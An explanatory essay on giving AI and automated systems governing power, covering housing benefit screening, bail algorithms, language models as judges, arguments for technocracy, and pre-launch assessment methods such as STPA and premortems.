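# Giving AI systems governing power: how to find the intended and unintended consequences before deployment

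## What it means to give a machine governing power

Governing power is the authority to make, apply or enforce decisions that bind people, such as granting a benefit, opening an investigation or awarding a public contract. Public bodies in several countries now leave part of this work to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes an official decision or supplies a score, ranking or recommendation on which it is based. Some governments, including the United Arab Emirates, plan to go further and use AI agents, which pursue a goal through several steps and act on other systems instead of returning one answer. A handover is any transfer of a decision from officials to a machine, whether in law or only in practice. The sponsors of a handover usually hope for speed, lower cost or more even treatment. Its other effects are harder to predict, and sponsors need to identify them before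 the system is used on real people.

### Making, applying and enforcing rules

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes governing as deciding on an institution's norms, putting them into effect and enforcing them. Housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of tenants on low incomes, involves all three. A legislature or ministry decides how much a household may earn and what counts as earnings. An officer applies these rules to a tenant's payslips and lease. The authority enforces them when it stops a payment, claims money back or investigates a tenant it suspects of hiding income.

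An officer who misreads a lease harms one household, while a badly written income rule harms every household it covers. When software applies the rules, mistakes in applying them can also harm many households, because one program handles every file. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that American defendants will reoffend. If the head of the company that owns it told the engineers to measure fairness differently, bail decisions could change across dozens of jurisdictions.

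Applying rules is also hard to separate from making them. Whoever turns a statute into code has to settle points that the statute left open. Polish job centres used software to sort the unemployed, and HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes mismatches between the legal text and the program, for instance in the rules for changing a person's category. It warns that such translation can create new legal norms. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that systems that learn from data both generate the rules and execute them. Managers set an objective, and an algorithm derives from past cases which patterns count. A department may think that it has handed over only the application of its criteria, when the machine also produced some of them.

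Caetano and colleagues note that algorithms are not legal subjects, so an official cannot legally delegate authority to one as they could to a deputy. An AI system may still exercise power in practice. According to Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), software that runs pre-programmed rules may be only a tool of the people who installed it, but a system that derives its programming from its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond its deployers' effective control, perhaps exercises power itself. The lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) holds that an AI system exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and deployers can neither foresee nor control. A system can meet this definition without being conscious or morally responsible. A minister who cannot predict what a system will do with people's claims has therefore given it power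 over those people as well as clerical work.

### Degrees of handover

Suppose that a tenant with irregular wages claims housing benefit, and that two of her payslips do not match what her employer told the tax office. The machine's part in what follows can be small or large:

1. It informs. Software collects the payslips, the lease and the tax record and marks the mismatch. An officer decides.
2. It recommends. The officer sees a score or a proposed outcome, such as refusal, beside the file.
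3. It decides unless an official objects. The refusal goes out after five days if no officer stops it.
4. It decides alone. No official looks at the claim unless the tenant appeals.
5. It rewrites the criteria. On the results of earlier claims, the system gives mismatched payslips more weight for every later claimant.

When software only recommends, a claim stays undecided if an overworked officer does nothing, but when software decides unless someone objects, the same inaction lets a refusal go out. Even summarizing, the lowest degree of power, can do harm, because a summary that omits the employer's letter of correction may settle the claim before the officer has read any of the file. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated even if the system only gives the officer a summary.

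The degree of governing power also depends on which decision one looks at. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims for review. In deciding the benefit itself, the algorithm at most makes a recommendation, because a person still examines the claim. But opening a review is also a use of governing power, and *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, calls it intrusive. If officials review whatever the algorithm flags, the algorithm in effect decides whom the state investigates.

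A machine that by law only recommends can also end up making the decisions, as happened in many Polish job centres. From 2014 the centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles by a score based on 24 pieces of data, and the profile determined which help a person could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they overrode the computer in just under 1 case in 100. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

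The override rate is only a rough measure, though, and it can overstate how much the computer decides. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, found that clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it. HIIG reports that some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. These workarounds aren't recorded as overrides, so the computer did not decide all of the other 99 cases in 100 on its own. To find out how much power has been handed over, someone has to watch how the staff use the system.

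Judges also sometimes look past the formal arrangement. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if the agency that produces it appears only to be advising a bank. This matters because European data protection law gives people additional rights when a decision about them is automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the judges relied on a factual finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. By that standard, a profile that clerks accept 99 times in 100 would look much like a decision.

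### What officials can know about a system in advance

The kind of software affects how much anyone can find out about its consequences before launch. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of system by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Three broader categories are enough for predicting consequences: fixed rules, statistical scores and AI agents.

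With fixed rules, programmers write out every condition, so anyone who has the code can take a tenant's file and work out by hand what the program will do with it. Predicting the program's effect on a whole population is harder. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a person can keep in mind, and that a perfectly clear rule can still have an effect nobody planned. They imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave. Programmers also make coding errors. The benefit eligibility systems of Florida, Texas and California typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted policy.

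Developers build a statistical score from past claims whose outcome they know, such as those that officers reviewed and found correct or incorrect. An algorithm identifies the features associated with incorrect claims, and the resulting model gives each new claim a number. Some models can be inspected. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using a logistic regression, essentially a weighted formula, and auditors can see which variables raise the score. With other models, including deep neural networks, even experts cannot see how the score is produced and can only feed in cases and observe the results. In either case, developers can estimate from past claims how often the score will be wrong, but not which tenants it will be wrong about, and the estimate holds only while new claims resemble the old ones.

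The AI agents that governments are now considering run on language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adapt to other tasks. An outside company has usually trained the model, and the department using it cannot fully inspect how. Even a model with no power to act can give answers its owner did not expect. For example, New York City did not sufficiently test its MyCity chatbot on local regulations before launching it to explain them to business owners, and the chatbot wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

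An agent can also take a series of actions, each depending on the one before. To resolve a doubtful housing claim, it might query the tax records, write to the employer, interpret the reply and suspend the payment. Testers can try many such paths but not all of them. Estonia is developing an early and much more limited version by adding a language model to Bürokratt, originally a rule-based government chatbot, so that it can query public data systems on a citizen's behalf. Rystrøm and colleagues write that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, and that people find it difficult to predict where agents will fail. They therefore want officials to monitor agents while they run and to be able to intervene, though a sponsor can learn little from such monitoring before an agent is deployed.

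### Intended, unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable effects

An effect of a handover is intended if the sponsors aimed at it, or if they knew of it and went ahead despite disliking it. Some would call the second kind "unintended but foreseen", but the sponsors still chose it. An effect is unintended if the sponsors neither aimed at it nor agreed to it, even if they could have foreseen it.

The British housing benefit algorithm had both intended and unintended effects. To justify using it on all claimants, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cited a limited live pilot in which two of every three high-risk cases reviewed involved the wrong amount of benefit. Whoever approved the system on that figure accepted that about one flag in three would be wrong, marking a case as suspect when nothing was wrong with it. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible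 fraud and error* (2024) reported that, over three years of real use, two-thirds of flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation. Big Brother Watch estimated that the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million. On these numbers, the department had in effect agreed to only about half of the wrong flags.

An unforeseen effect is one that the sponsors did not think of. It is unforeseeable only if no method available at the time would have revealed it. The effect of the rule that penalises maternity leave is probably foreseeable, because an analyst could run the rule on last year's applicants and count the refusals by sex. Whether the DWP's wrong flags were foreseeable depends on how closely the pilot's cases resembled the later ones, and on whether anyone had the means to check.

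Whether a harm was unforeseeable also depends on who failed to foresee it. Before Poland's job-centre system launched, the country's data protection authority and civil society groups criticised its lack of transparency and its handling of personal data, so the government could hardly call those problems unforeseeable. Sponsors still have a motive to make that claim. Risk and compliance practitioners told Caetano and colleagues that organisations often have tacit incentives to under-report risk, and an official who did not look for a harm will find it convenient to say that nobody could have seen it. Foreseeability also changes as testing improves, since an effect that is unforeseeable in an agent today may be easy to find once someone has built a good test for it.

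### Where opinions divide

People commonly take four positions on handing decisions to machines, and many hold a mixture of them. The first is that a machine should take over any decision it measurably makes better than the officials it replaces. Caetano and colleagues cite evidence that officials' judgments are often biased and inconsistent. The second is that nobody should launch a system until someone has studied whom it may harm and asked whether the task calls for AI at all. The third is that people should keep some decisions however well the machine performs. One reason, Lazar argues, is that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to the community they govern. The fourth is that many separate handovers, each defensible by itself, could together leave people with little influence over their own institutions, a process called gradual disempowerment.

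Much of the disagreement is about facts. An assessment is worth the delay if sponsors can usually foresee harm; otherwise it may produce paperwork and false comfort. If human review does not work, a system whose decisions stand unless an official objects is in practice deciding alone. Pre-launch tests have some track record with rule-based and scoring systems, but whether their results carry over to agents is much less certain. Even if all the facts were known, people would still disagree about how to weigh benefits that arrive soon against harms that are hard to undo. For example, an authority that wrongly stops a tenant's benefit can repay her later, but she may already have lost her flat.

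## The case for letting machines decide where they decide better

Supporters of handing decisions to machines begin with the mistakes that officials already make. An overworked officer who misreads a tenant's payslips can cost her the rent money, just as a program can. If a machine would make fewer mistakes, an authority that refuses to use it lets the extra ones continue, and people lose money, go to jail or lose their homes as a result. These people are hard to identify. Newspapers can photograph a family that a new program wrongly refused, but nobody can tell which of the families that officers refused last year would have received money from the program.

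A machine's error rate means little unless the performance of the existing human process has also been measured, because the argument depends on comparing the two. People also have to agree on what counts as an error. They do for some decisions, but for others that is what they are arguing about.

### How much officials disagree

Asylum decisions show how much officials can differ. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges who heard applicants of the same nationality in the same court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard her case. The figures don't show which of the two was closer to the law, and a program could be perfectly consistent but still wrong if, for example, it refused every Colombian.

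Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this scatter "noise" in their book of that name (2021) and distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. A fixed formula has no noise, since it always gives the same answer for the same file, but it can still be biased.

Some of the noise comes from events that have nothing to do with the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, judges with a poor record of overrides became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The extra jailing had no detectable effect on misconduct. These judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and in a survey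 they attached far more importance to race than the better judges did.

Officials are also slow, often because of the procedures they must follow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. A machine could sort the comments faster, but it would not remove the legal duties behind the delay.

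### The New York bail study

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the accused will wait for trial at home or in jail. Much of this decision is a prediction about whether the person will return to court and avoid committing a crime before trial. Researchers can later check the prediction for people who were released, so bail is an unusually good setting for comparing judges with a machine.

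Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The records included each person's charge, criminal record, age and the judge's decision, as well as what happened next to those who were released. They trained an algorithm on some of the released defendants and kept other cases back to test it. Their method, gradient-boosted trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the ones before, and combines them into a probability that a defendant will misbehave if released. They did not give the algorithm the defendants' race. They could then rank everyone by predicted risk and simulate a rule that jails the highest-risk people first.

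When the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same file is risky, because the judge also saw him in court. Suppose two young men have identical charges and records, but an employer comes to court to vouch for only one of them. The judge releases that man and jails the other. If judges use such clues well, jailed defendants are more dangerous than released defendants with the same files, and a simulation that relies on the files will make the algorithm look better than it is.

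Researchers can partly get around this problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, with a similar mix of defendants in both groups. If the algorithm jailed the 10 it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judges' 90, 80 would remain. The records show how many of those 80 missed court, because the lenient judges released all of them. If fewer of them missed court than of the 80 the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate.

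But this comparison covers only extra jailing, so it cannot show what happens when the algorithm frees someone whom even the lenient judges jailed. For their citywide simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on how released defendants with similar files behaved. They then checked how the result changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than estimated.

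In the simulation, the algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city could also choose smaller reductions in both, but it could not get both in full. Violent crime and racial disparities in jailing also fell.

"Crime" in these headline figures means failing to appear in court, because under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk. A judge who jailed a man because she feared he would hurt his former partner would look like a poor forecaster by this measure, although she was predicting a different risk. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss this problem, noting that judges may care specifically about violence or racial inequality, which the algorithm does not predict.

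Angelova and colleagues answered the objection more directly. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes, new violent crimes and a measure weighted by social cost. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked at random. The remaining tenth beat it, apparently by using facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. This strongly supports the first position, though a court that automated every decision would lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides.

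Both studies hold the release rate fixed and examine which defendants should be released, so neither determines how many people a court should jail. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk more accurately than most judges, but someone still has to choose the cutoff for release, and that choice depends on how much jail time is justified to prevent a missed hearing.

### What happened when judges got the scores

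Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011 but left the decisions with its judges. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," the law professor Megan Stevenson told the outlet.

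Her 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the change in how judges set bail only slightly increased the number of people who left jail. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for differing regional trends. A brief summarised in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) similarly found that in both states the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but judges mostly carried on as before. Judges can also ignore recommendations from people. *Judging Risk* notes that a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

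The scores achieved little in Kentucky, where judges were free to ignore them. Someone who favours handover can fairly infer that this freedom is why the gains disappeared, and argue that the machine should decide instead. But this does not confirm that the gains would have appeared if judges had been bound by the scores. The scores were trained on records from courts that did not have to follow them, and defendants, lawyers and police may all behave differently in a court that must.

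A later Kentucky programme comes closer to a real test because it took the judge out of the decision. It automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail to pay. Albright (*No Money Bail, No Problems?*, 2025) estimates that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an effect too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

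The cut in detention looks similar to the 41.9% cut in the New York simulation, although the two figures measure different things in different populations. In Kentucky, however, defendants missed more hearings, which did not happen in the simulation. Many people would accept more missed hearings in exchange for less detention, but a court clerk who has to reschedule the hearings or a victim waiting for the trial might not, and more accurate prediction would not resolve that disagreement.

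### Language models as judges

Unlike a bail algorithm, which returns a number, a language model can read the whole case file, apply the law and write a judgment. It could therefore in principle take over decisions that nobody has managed to reduce to a score.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a mock appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant had been convicted of war crimes, and the researchers varied whether the file portrayed him sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions while sympathy did not, and the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

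The experiment measures a difference between two ways of judging, but which is better depends on a prior view about how judges ought to decide. Someone who wants judges to follow precedent will prefer the model and see the professionals' sympathy as the kind of noise that sends one defendant to prison and frees another, while someone who thinks a judge should soften a harsh rule when applying it to a real person will prefer the professionals. In a bail case, a missed court date can show who was right, but nothing that happens after these judgments can.

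Many administrative decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of judgment. Whether a tenant earned more than the limit in March has a correct answer, so an authority can count how often an officer and a language model each get it right. Whether she had a good reason for missing an interview depends partly on how strict the authority wants to be. A language model may also answer that second question differently when someone rewords the instructions, so its consistency needs testing too.

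### The reliable decision machine

Decisions about bail and benefits apply policy. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks whether machines should also make policy. To set aside doubts about their ability, he imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it produces policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the goals significantly better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box arrives at its policies, even in retrospect. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

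Sætra bases his case for letting AI decide on three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that the society should adopt whichever policies do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. He assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and says that the AI of 2020 could not support such a government.

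Much of the paper answers objections, including that people may need to take part in politics to live well, or may refuse to accept a government in which they have no part. Sætra replies that few citizens shape policy today, and that citizens could gain influence if politics dealt mainly with society's goals. Another objection is that a machine without morality should not make decisions about human welfare. He answers that this rule, applied strictly, would ban self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that a machine with no moral nature cannot be morally corrupted. Albania's government also claimed incorruptibility as an advantage of the virtual minister it appointed in 2025. For accountability, he proposes holding the machine's makers legally responsible or having a human council control it.

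His reply on opacity is less convincing. He points out that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, so they could judge the machine by its results too. That may be enough for a minister who reviews a tax policy after five years, but it does little for a person who wants to contest one decision now. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a philosophical reply to the view that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate, traces the problem to what opacity leads to, which is breaches of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to it. On that account, good average results do not excuse a refusal that nobody can explain if the person refused had a right to an explanation.

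Sætra's defence requires that people keep control of society's fundamental goals, preferably through a democratic process, and that there be supervision, backup and a way to scale the machine back. He calls his own defence shallow, partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and liberty. Later, on the podcast Pondering AI, he said that societies always mix technocracy with democracy but should be wary of going "all out".

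The hardest part of Sætra's argument to accept is the clean split between goals, which people choose, and means, which the machine finds. One of his examples is a system that sets speed limits and traffic lights to keep traffic moving and casualties low. It can improve both up to a point, but beyond that, faster traffic causes more deaths, and somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to prevent one death. A public vote for "safe and efficient roads" doesn't decide this. If citizens settle every such trade-off, they are back to making detailed policy. If they don't, the machine's designers settle it when they write the objective, and Sætra warns that designers' values and profit motives influence what they build.

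### Lawful and accountable machines

An agency with a clear objective still needs legal authority to let a machine pursue it. Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American law already leaves considerable room for this. Congress may delegate decisions to an agency if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide them, and a learning algorithm cannot run until someone states its objective mathematically. In their view the algorithm is a tool that officials choose and answer for, which avoids the problem that software cannot legally be anyone's deputy. On due process, American courts weigh the individual's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. An algorithm that errs less often than officials do would count in the agency's favour.

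This is a defence of legality, and the law has changed since. In *Loper Bright* (2024), as Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court ended the deference that judges used to give to agencies' readings of the law. An agency that writes a debatable reading of a statute into code can therefore expect less protection when someone challenges it. The requirement to state an objective mathematically forces an agency to be explicit, which is an improvement on an officer's unspoken preferences. But legislators often leave a phrase such as "suitable work" vague because they could not agree on it, and the programmers then have to decide what it means.

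More recent writers claim that AI could make officials easier to hold to account, as well as faster. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that responsibility need not be lost when a bureaucracy adopts AI, and that where it is lost, somebody designed or bought the system badly. A digital system can keep complete, searchable records of who decided what, but only if the buyer insists on them. They would allow AI into a bureaucracy on three conditions: named people remain accountable for its results, the staff who work with it can verify that it functions correctly, and it does not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to pursue its two aims.

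Two aims of public administration can conflict: carrying out the law faithfully and what Schmitz and Bryson call stewardship, the long-term stability of public institutions. A system that carries out each new government's instructions at once serves the first aim. Officials with differing moral views serve the second when they question an order or report abuse. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI could improve one at the expense of the other. A ministry that measures only how quickly and exactly its new system follows instructions would record a success even if stewardship had suffered.

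Caputo takes the argument further. Expertise makes agencies capable, he writes, but it also makes them hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand, and each new procedure meant to fix this has made government slower and more obscure. AI might relieve both problems because overseers can use it too. An agency could process masses of claims with it, while a court or a committee of Congress uses it to search the record and bring out the assumptions on which a decision rests. American federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them classed as high-impact, so he wants the law to catch up in three ways:

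- A "Model and System Dossier" would document the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system used in an official action.
- When an update changes a system so much that it amounts to amending the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a fresh legal process.
- Courts would defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to their expertise.

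Caputo thinks agencies could build this with current technology, given testing in each field and legal safeguards, but it remains a proposal. Its weakest point is probably the phrase "set standards". An accurate audit might find that, for every 100 claimants, a benefits system wrongly refuses 3 who are eligible and pays 5 who are not, while the officers before it wrongly refused 5 and paid 3. Whether the new system is better depends on whether it is worse to leave a family without rent money or to pay someone who isn't entitled to it, and the auditors have no special authority to decide that.

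## The case for assessing first and how consequences are looked for

People who want assessment first would measure the officers' errors as well as the machine's before launch, and look for harms that error rates don't cover. They consider a handover acceptable once its sponsors have looked for its effects, measured those they can and reduced the harmful ones.

Appeals can't replace assessment before deployment, because a faulty program can harm hundreds of households before a tribunal hears the first appeal. A tenant who distrusts the program can't take her claim to another authority. Sponsors who have already paid for a system also have little wish to find out that it works badly. But officers keep making their own mistakes during an assessment, so the delay is justified only if the assessment reveals enough harm.

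An invented case shows how assessors look for consequences. A council receives 1,000 applications for housing benefit each month. It wants to buy a screen, which uses a statistical score to pick out applications likely to contain a fault (wrong or missing information that would change the payment). An officer would check every application the screen picks. Each check takes three weeks, and the tenant receives nothing until it is finished. The council would pay all the other applicants straight away.

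### The aim and the baseline

The council begins by writing down what the screen is for, who benefits and who is harmed. "Reduce fraud" is too vague, because many faults in applications are honest mistakes and some leave the tenant with too little money. A more useful aim is to find more faulty applications without delaying more correct ones. Managers may not be used to being this precise. Caetano and colleagues point out that staff apply common sense to unclear instructions, but an AI system won't.

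Taxpayers would gain from the screen, and so would tenants whose mistakes had cost them money, but tenants with correct applications would have to wait longer. An ordinary list of project risks could easily leave these tenants out. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes two older catalogues of software risk that were written mainly from the organisation's point of view. Only one of the 12 risks in the first and two of the 64 in the second concern harm to users or the public.

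The next step is to establish the baseline. At present, officers use their own judgment to choose 100 applications a month for a full check, and they find faults in 12. Nobody knows how many of the other 900 are faulty. To find out, the council has to check a random sample of them just as thoroughly. Suppose the sample suggests that 18 of the 900 are faulty. Then about 30 applications a month are faulty, and the officers find 12 of them while delaying 88 tenants who did nothing wrong.

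### Merton's reasons for failing to foresee

In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people so often fail to foresee what their actions will bring about. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, counts five sources in his answer. The council can turn each into a question about its screen:

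- **Ignorance**, including the sheer complexity of events. What does the council not know about its applicants? It may have no idea how many get their wages in cash.
- **Error.** Which past success is the council relying on? A screen that worked in a city of salaried tenants may fail in a town of seasonal workers.
- **The immediacy of interests.** What do the sponsors want so much that they have stopped thinking about anything else? If the finance director has already put the savings into this year's budget, nobody will be keen to raise an effect that appears next year.
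- **Basic values.** What would the council do whatever the consequences? Councillors who regard every wrong payment as an offence against honest taxpayers may not ask how many eligible people a strict check puts off applying.
- **Predictions made public.** What will people do once they know about the screen?

More research can reduce ignorance and error. It helps much less when an interest or a conviction keeps the sponsors from looking, because they also decide what the research covers. For questions about interest and conviction, the council needs someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as an auditor or a tenants' adviser.

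### Drawing who controls whom

Merton's questions may suggest what the council is likely to overlook, but they do not take it through the system part by part. Safety engineers have methods for that, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental firm in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's motion disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed them.

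Something similar could happen at the council. The tax office might update its wage records once a month, exactly as agreed, while the screen correctly compares those records with the latest payslip. Together they would flag everyone who had just received a pay rise.

An STPA begins by listing the things people value and could lose, and the conditions that could lead to those losses. Here the losses include a tenant's home and public money paid in error. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted the method to AI and added losses such as privacy and autonomy, which safety engineers had not usually considered.

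The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls whom, with commands going down and information coming back up. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) puts managers at the top, human operators below them and automated controllers below the operators. At the council, the order may be reversed, because the screen controls the officers if managers require them to hold every application it flags. Rismani and colleagues found the same reversal in a Dutch system for warning doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The system was meant to advise, but it would constrain doctors' decisions if a hospital made its use mandatory. The diagram also shows where information is missing. If appeals go to a tribunal and nobody reports the results to the developers, the developers will not learn which flags were wrong.

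For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or kept up too long. Three commands at the council give these answers:

| Command | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen holds a payment | The council overpays a tenant, who must later return money she has spent | A tenant with a correct application misses her rent | The hold begins after the first payment, when she has already signed a lease | The hold continues after an officer has cleared the file |
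| An officer releases a payment | A correct application waits for months | An officer clears 40 files unread at the end of a shift | The money arrives after the eviction notice | Does not apply, since a release has no duration |
| Managers suspend the screen | It goes on using corrupted wage data | They switch off a working screen and the officers cannot cope | They act only after a month of wrong holds | They restart it before anyone has corrected the data |

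An entry is useful only if it describes the circumstances that make the command harmful. "The screen wrongly holds a payment" is too general. "The screen holds a payment while the wage data are older than the payslip" can become a rule that the screen must not hold payments based on out-of-date wage data. The analysts then work backwards to how this could happen. For example, the tax office might have announced a delay in an email that nobody in the benefits department saw.

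The method assumes the worst case, so an entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. A tenant's right to appeal does not make a wrong hold acceptable, because she may not appeal in time. Rismani and colleagues add that retraining or updating an AI system may make its safeguards inadequate, a cause seldom present in older machinery. The council would have to repeat part of the analysis whenever the supplier changed the model.

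Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of harmful command, which form the columns of the analysis table, are provably complete. But analysts still have to fill in the cells, and they can only write down what occurs to them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that assessors can easily assume a narrower range of behaviour than the real system can reach.

The evidence for STPA is encouraging but comes largely from people who developed or promote it. According to the handbook, comparisons with older techniques always showed that STPA found every cause the older ones did and many more, at a lower cost. STPA's inventors wrote the handbook, which refers readers to presentations at their own workshops. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems and found that the basic steps carried over, but they did not compare its results numerically with another method's.

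The material in the analysis can also grow exponentially, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), which proposes that language models do the repetitive parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would have decision-makers do one such exercise themselves. They would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to look for missed problems using prompts such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". They would also have to find two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. A council could sensibly use language models and also have its decision-makers do the exercise, since a complete table is of little use if the manager who approves the launch does not understand it.

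### Imagining failure and asking tenants

Hazard analysis works forward from the design, whereas a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, works back from an imagined failure. The council's staff suppose that a year has passed and the screen has ended in scandal, and each person writes down why. An officer might recall that the tax office changes its file format every April. Someone else might predict that landlords will stop letting to benefit claimants once payments start arriving late. Because everyone is already assuming failure, people can mention a problem without opposing the project.

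*Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports a related effect from a pilot workshop in which experts imagined how someone could misuse a proposed AI capability and then worked on ways to prevent it. Groups discussed weaknesses more candidly because they knew from the start that they would get a chance to fix them. This finding comes from one workshop, but a council can easily act on it by announcing beforehand that it has set aside time and money to change the design.

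Besides staff, who know how the office works, the council can consult tenants, who know what three weeks without a payment would do to them. It can ask tenants whose claims it delayed last year who lent them money, whether their landlord waited and what they could not prove on paper. It should ask them before signing a contract, while their answers can still change the system. Tenants are unlikely to estimate error rates well, so their evidence cannot replace testing.

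The harms the council finds also depend on which tenants it hears from. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to sort harms that people had described in comments on the online forum Reddit, and cautions that both the source and the analysis affected whose harms appeared. A council that relied on an online survey would likewise hear less about harms to tenants who have no internet access or little English. Advice centres and food banks could help it reach them.

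### How many harms people find in advance

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many templates and questionnaires for AI impact assessment, and newer tools that use a language model to suggest possible harms. But assessors can leave these forms blank. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their AI models on the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's default text in place.

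Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers did describe with risks listed by researchers and with 869 real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which made up over half of the recorded harms. Researchers gave more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. Neither group said much about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest a likely reason is that such harms depend on what people choose to do with a system, which is hard to predict.

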